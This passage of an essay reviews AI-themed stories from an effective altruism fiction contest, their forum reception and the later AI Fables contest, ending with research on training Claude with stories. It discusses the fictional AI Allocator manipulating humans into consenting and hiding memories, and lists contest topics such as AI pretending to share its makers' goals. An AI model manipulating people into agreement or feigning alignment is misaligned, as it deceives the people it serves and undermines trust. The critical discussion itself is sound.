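She asks whether Allocator will now seal off her memories. Allocator replies that it will if she wishes. She doesn't really want it to, but she asks whether it's important, and Allocator says yes. She reflects that "some alarmingly large number" of her past selves have sat there and chosen to carry on. Then she decides she wants to give people the stars, and consents.

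So Kit must lose a friend and then forget she had one. Wahls doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that Allocator needs a guide whose delight is sincere, and someone who remembered the earlier departures might warn the next sleeper on the first day. Forgetting also affects how well Kit can decide. If Allocator gave every pilot the same odds, about four of every twenty she befriended would never return. Kit only ever remembers one goodbye, but a guide who remembered all twenty might refuse to go through another.

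Her reason for agreeing is generous, but expanding to the stars would only delay the problem. A population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow the space its ships can reach, because even at the speed of light the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time. People would then have to have fewer children or make fewer copies, and Allocator won't interfere with that.

It does apologise, and says that it experiences regret, although Kit may find this unlikely. She had earlier assumed that it had no emotions and that every expression on its enormous floating face was for whoever was watching. Wahls gives no way to tell whether its regret is real or just one more thing that helps Kit say yes.

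In *Strange Horizons, June 5, 2017*, a review for Tangent Online, Silverwolf called the story comedy and satire, set in an exaggerated version of today's social media. She found the end more serious, "and even inspiring". Both descriptions are fair, though how inspiring the end is depends on how much a reader trusts Allocator. Silverwolf also described Kit as a typical human being of her time, but Allocator tells Charlie that Kit is one of the more relatable people available and that he would find nearly all the others frightening and incomprehensible. The future is therefore much stranger than the jokes suggest, and Charlie sees only the part that Allocator thinks he can stand.

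Baldeneaux, in *Nebula Nominated Short Stories Novelettes*, was more critical and thought that technology in the story had gone "a touch too far" and had replaced true human interaction and spirit with simulations. The elves support that view, but Kit and Charlie don't, since they become friends largely by being birds together and Kit's grief when he leaves is real.

### Two frozen men

*The Adventure*, Armstrong's long entry that won no prize, also starts with a dying man who is frozen and wakes among simulated worlds under the care of superintelligent machines. In both stories his first hour is odd and funny and he eventually goes into space, but they differ on what would make him happy.

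Armstrong treats happiness partly as an engineering problem, and the sweet that Grant eats in the museum solves it for a while. Wahls's story has no such remedy. Charlie can have any pleasant life he likes but tires of his first choice within ten years, and Allocator says that the dangerous mission will make him happier than Allocator or Kit ever could. That is plausible about Charlie, but his ten years were hardly a fair test of a pleasant life. He spent them in a universe where nothing happened, although Kit's account of the role-players suggests that there were universes with orcs in them.

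The two stories treat consent in nearly opposite ways. Grant's granddaughter restores his old personality without asking, based on a prediction that he will approve afterwards. Allocator isn't allowed to infer consent, so it asks Charlie before first uploading him and again before sending him to the stars. Formally, Charlie is treated better, although nobody asks him before curing his cancer. But the two men end up in much the same position, because somebody who could foresee each man's answer chose the circumstances in which to ask him. Each man also has a companion whose role he doesn't understand at first. Grant's companion turns out to be a version of himself, while Charlie's companion, Kit, comes to believe that Allocator made her into the person it needed.

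The authors also differ over what people are for once machines can do everything better. For Armstrong, people can set themselves projects, like Grant's campaign to explore the solar system, and it doesn't matter much that the Powers could have managed without him. Charlie wants to be needed, and he is needed only because of the safety rules. If the programmers had trusted Allocator more, it could have sent the probes itself, and Charlie would still be looking for something useful to do.

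## How the AI stories were received, 2021 to 2026

Rosenberg's *Metal or Mortal*, about the robot that turns down three wishes, had 7 points and no comments on 14 January 2026, more than four years after the contest closed. On 15 January, Gertler's page for the contest tag showed 378 points and 47 comments for *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing*, the fantasy that won first prize.

*The Reason Why*, fan fiction based on the video game Final Fantasy XIV, did even worse. In June 2026 the EA Forum's *Effective altruism art and fiction* page, which is also the source of the count for *The Sorcerer in Chains* below, listed it with 2 points and no comments. Its author, b_sen, entered the story because of the ideas in it but hadn't meant to promote AI safety.

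| Entry | Prize | Points | Comments | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing* | First | 378 | 47 | January 2026 |
| *The Reset Button* | Honorable mention | 109 | 16 | January 2026 |
| *Remove An Omnivore's Statue?* | None | 81 | 27 | January 2026 |
| *The Sorcerer in Chains* | Honorable mention | 17 | 0 | June 2026 |
| *Metal or Mortal* (AI) | None | 7 | 0 | January 2026 |
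| *The Reason Why* (AI) | None | 2 | 0 | June 2026 |

The two AI stories that won prizes, *Noumenon* and *Utopia, LOL?*, were not among the fifteen posts at the top of the tag page that January, the lowest of which had 28 points. They probably had modest scores, but the list isn't conclusive, because it also omits *Blue bird and black bird*, a contest entry with 74 points. None of the twelve comments under the winners' announcement discussed an AI story.

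### Why the scores mean little

Karma scores often didn't match the judges' choices. *The Detection* won $1,000 and had 18 points on another copy of Gertler's page, while *The Reset Button* won $250 and had six times as many. The satire about the omnivore's statue won nothing but outscored all three second-prize winners. Votes from established users count for more on the Forum, so a story's score depends partly on who read it.

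Timing probably mattered too. Ten entries with the contest's name in their titles, including *The Reason Why*, were posted in the last 24 hours before the deadline. None of the ten has a comment, and only *The Sorcerer in Chains* has more than 5 points. Joshua Ingle had posted *The Reset Button* six weeks earlier, when a story on the Forum was still a novelty. Wagner's piece on the Toba supervolcano was also a late entry and has 55 points, but it had a prize to attract readers.

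*The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing* had the biggest advantage. It was submitted through the private form and posted on the Forum only on the day of the results, so its first readers there could already know it had won $10,000. They didn't have to find it among many other entries, and anyone tired of contest fiction had long been able to hide the tag.

Even an accurate score would measure the opinion of Forum voters, most of whom had already heard of effective altruism, whereas Gertler wanted stories for people who hadn't. *Utopia, LOL?* had reached outside readers through Strange Horizons years before anyone on the Forum could vote on it. A score of 7 shows that *Metal or Mortal* made little impression on Forum regulars, but readers new to effective altruism might have liked it more.

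### Attempts to spread the winners

When the contest launched, Gertler thought it very likely that CEA would share the best submissions on social media and in its newsletter. Some might also be added to the EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings, or to the syllabus of CEA's online courses. He had left CEA by the time he announced the winners, so he passed the detailed plans to whoever took over his job and asked readers to share the work themselves.

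Some entrants made it easy for readers to learn more. *The Dark Green Bottle*, the fable about King Tralburg and the two spirits, ends with links to an introduction to AI risk from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and a guide to careers in AI safety from 80,000 Hours. Gertler had said he would welcome such notes, but these links help only readers who reach the end of the story.

The most ambitious idea in the comments was a podcast of the winning stories. MichaelA thought that good human readings could have quite a high impact for little money, citing the success of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter book, which has an audio version, and of podcasts about effective altruism. MichaelA admitted not having checked any of this, including how many people had come to the movement through the Harry Potter recording rather than the text.

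MichaelA nevertheless offered to guarantee up to $1,500, including at least $500 for a microphone and $20 an hour for up to five hours of work per hour of finished audio. After the microphone, that would pay for about ten hours of recordings. Another commenter, finm, estimated that the winning stories would make roughly one audiobook. The offer applied only if MichaelA judged the readings clearly better than a machine's, and MichaelA preferred that a larger funder pay.

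Finm offered to manage the project. He also wanted people to record a series of conversations about AI that MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had recently published. Raymond D, who wrote *The Detection*, agreed that many people would find the conversations easier to approach as audio. The conversations, which were transcripts of real arguments rather than stories, were the only writings about AI that anyone in the discussion singled out for recording.

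Four days after the results, David Reinstein announced that he had read the first-prize story for the EA Forum podcast. He hoped more recordings would follow, but nobody in the thread announced one of an AI story. Nick Lowry, a member of a local EA group, made a folder of excerpts from every winning story for Instagram. This is the only effort to publicise the winners that clearly included *Noumenon* and *Utopia, LOL?*.

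The Forum also has a series called *Winners of the Creative Writing Contest* that collects the prizewinning work. It lists eleven posts and comments that link to Gertler's announcement, the latest from September 2022. One is the contest's own launch post, and two are copies of the same article. None of the eleven has AI in its title, and a link to the announcement doesn't show that anyone was interested in a particular story.

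Two editors reprinted *Utopia, LOL?* in anthologies, but it was already a Nebula finalist before the contest, so Gertler's judges deserve little credit for its success. There is no sign in these discussions that anyone recorded, reprinted or taught the other AI entries.

### Wagner's verdict and the AI Fables contest

In July 2023 DaystarEld, one of the 2021 judges, opened a second writing contest on the Forum, only for stories about AI. A commenter worried that the stories would stay on EA blogs and never reach the people who most needed them. Wagner, a past winner of both Gertler's contest and a contest for visions of a future with AI, agreed, expecting that "even the winning stories don't get a huge amount of circulation".

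Wagner thought the real impact would come from one story that spread far beyond the movement, which is hard to write on purpose. He advised people to start with something that had already spread, such as one of Yudkowsky's essays or a popular tweet, and improve it, illustrate it or turn it into a video. He was spending most of his EA effort on this at the YouTube channel Rational Animations. The channel had already animated *500 Million, But Not A Single One More*, one of the four works Gertler recommended as models in 2021.

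This fits Wagner's earlier view that nothing would replace the paperclip example. Both times he assumed that stories which spread are rare and that writers can't reliably produce them. But people who follow his advice and adapt popular work depend on others taking the chance of writing the original. Wagner half conceded this by adding that writing stories is fun and that $3,000 was a reasonable amount to spend on the possibility of a hit.

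DaystarEld replied that if the contest produced a good collection of stories, the organisers could find ways to publish some or all of them as books, audiobooks or animations. Another commenter supported making videos. His rough estimate from Twitter was that a few hundred people would watch a video he recommended, but probably fewer than ten would read a short story. He suggested treating the contest as a call for film pitches, and asked whether it would be better to collect the best existing fiction about artificial minds from the two centuries since *Frankenstein*. DaystarEld was open to that too, and accepted nominations of older work.

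DaystarEld (2023), in *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!*, gave writers much more direction than Gertler had. Instead of choosing their subject freely, they had to help readers understand a particular feature of AI or its risks, and DaystarEld supplied a list. It included:

- neural networks as black boxes, whose workings even their makers can't easily read;
- AI systems that think in ways alien to us;
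- a system that learns a different goal from the one its designers trained it towards;
- a system that only pretends to share its makers' goals;
- arms races that produce an outcome nobody wants;
- the danger of giving rights to machines that have no inner life, as well as the possibility that some machines deserve them.

DaystarEld also wanted characters who take threats to humanity's survival seriously without being overwhelmed by dread, and stories that help readers understand and cope with the issues instead of preaching at them. This is a more modest aim than replacing the paperclip machine, because a story that explained one of these ideas well could succeed even if it never became famous.

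The terms were different too. DaystarEld would judge only the first 6,000 words and wouldn't penalise spelling mistakes, because he wanted "the seed of a good story". Writers could even send an outline, and they could submit privately from the start, which avoided the argument about publication rights that Gertler had faced. The prizes were $1,500, $1,000 and $500, and some entrants might get a place at a writing retreat in Oxford. The $3,000 total was less than a third of the first prize in 2021, but all of it was for stories about AI, which had won $1,250 in total in the earlier contest.

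DaystarEld put the number of submissions over about two months at 33 to 40, depending on how they are counted. Gertler had received 44 after a month, but those covered every subject and included recommendations of old work. The narrower contest therefore seems to have attracted far more AI fiction for much less money. Its brief was probably one reason, but ChatGPT had also come out between the two contests, and by then many more people had something to say about AI.

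DaystarEld described the second contest as a follow-up to *AI Fables*, the LessWrong discussion in which one commenter warned against stories about obedient genies. The announcement doesn't present the second contest as a result of the first, but DaystarEld and Alexander Wales had both been judges in 2021, and Wales came second in the new contest with *The Oracle and the Agent*.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, won first prize with *The King and the Golem*. The story is about trust in people, tools and beliefs, and about how hard it is to verify that something deserves trust, a problem the magic glass spared King Tralburg. It also suggests that trusting nothing has drawbacks.

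The results post received no comments, fewer than the winners' announcement in 2021. An animation of Ngo's story came out a year later, in November 2024, and the account that had introduced Rational Animations to the Forum posted it there. DaystarEld had therefore been right that a new story from a small contest could become a video. Wagner's doubt about circulation still stands, because this was one story out of more than thirty, and the Forum post announcing the video had only 50 points and one comment.

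### Paperclips and another kind of reader

None of these stories has replaced the paperclip machine as an example, and ABC News and Engelsberg Ideas both still used it in 2026. Writers evidently still expect a general audience to follow it, though two articles are too few to show how often journalists choose it over other examples.

The novelist Béchard also uses the paperclip example. *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence* describes how Béchard paused over it while reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Béchard accepted the warning but thought another disaster far more likely, in which an AI follows human values too rigidly. In the resulting novel, *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, an AI told to protect people separates them forever, since people are the greatest danger to each other, and then gives each of them a private reality built from their desires.

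This is close to what Wagner had asked for in 2021, a longer and more immersive story for people who already know about paperclips. But when Béchard described the scenario to a friend, the friend asked, "Where do I sign up?" A pleasant prison may be a more interesting idea than being turned into paperclips, which nobody would want, but it works as a warning only if readers find it unpleasant.

Stories about AI are now used to train AI, a use that Gertler's contest didn't consider. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training on stories in which AIs behave well helped to reduce misbehaviour, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. In another experiment, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to almost nothing on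 a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases resembling that test improved scores on it but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

The researchers didn't test the contest's stories, and many would be odd choices because Gertler had asked for a story about AI risk, which usually needs an AI that does something wrong. Even the well-meaning machines are doubtful examples. Allocator, in *Utopia, LOL?*, politely manipulates Charlie into saying yes. A human reader can enjoy noticing the trick, but a developer would worry that a model might learn it. Rosenberg's robot is a safer example because it tells the truth and doesn't want unlimited power.
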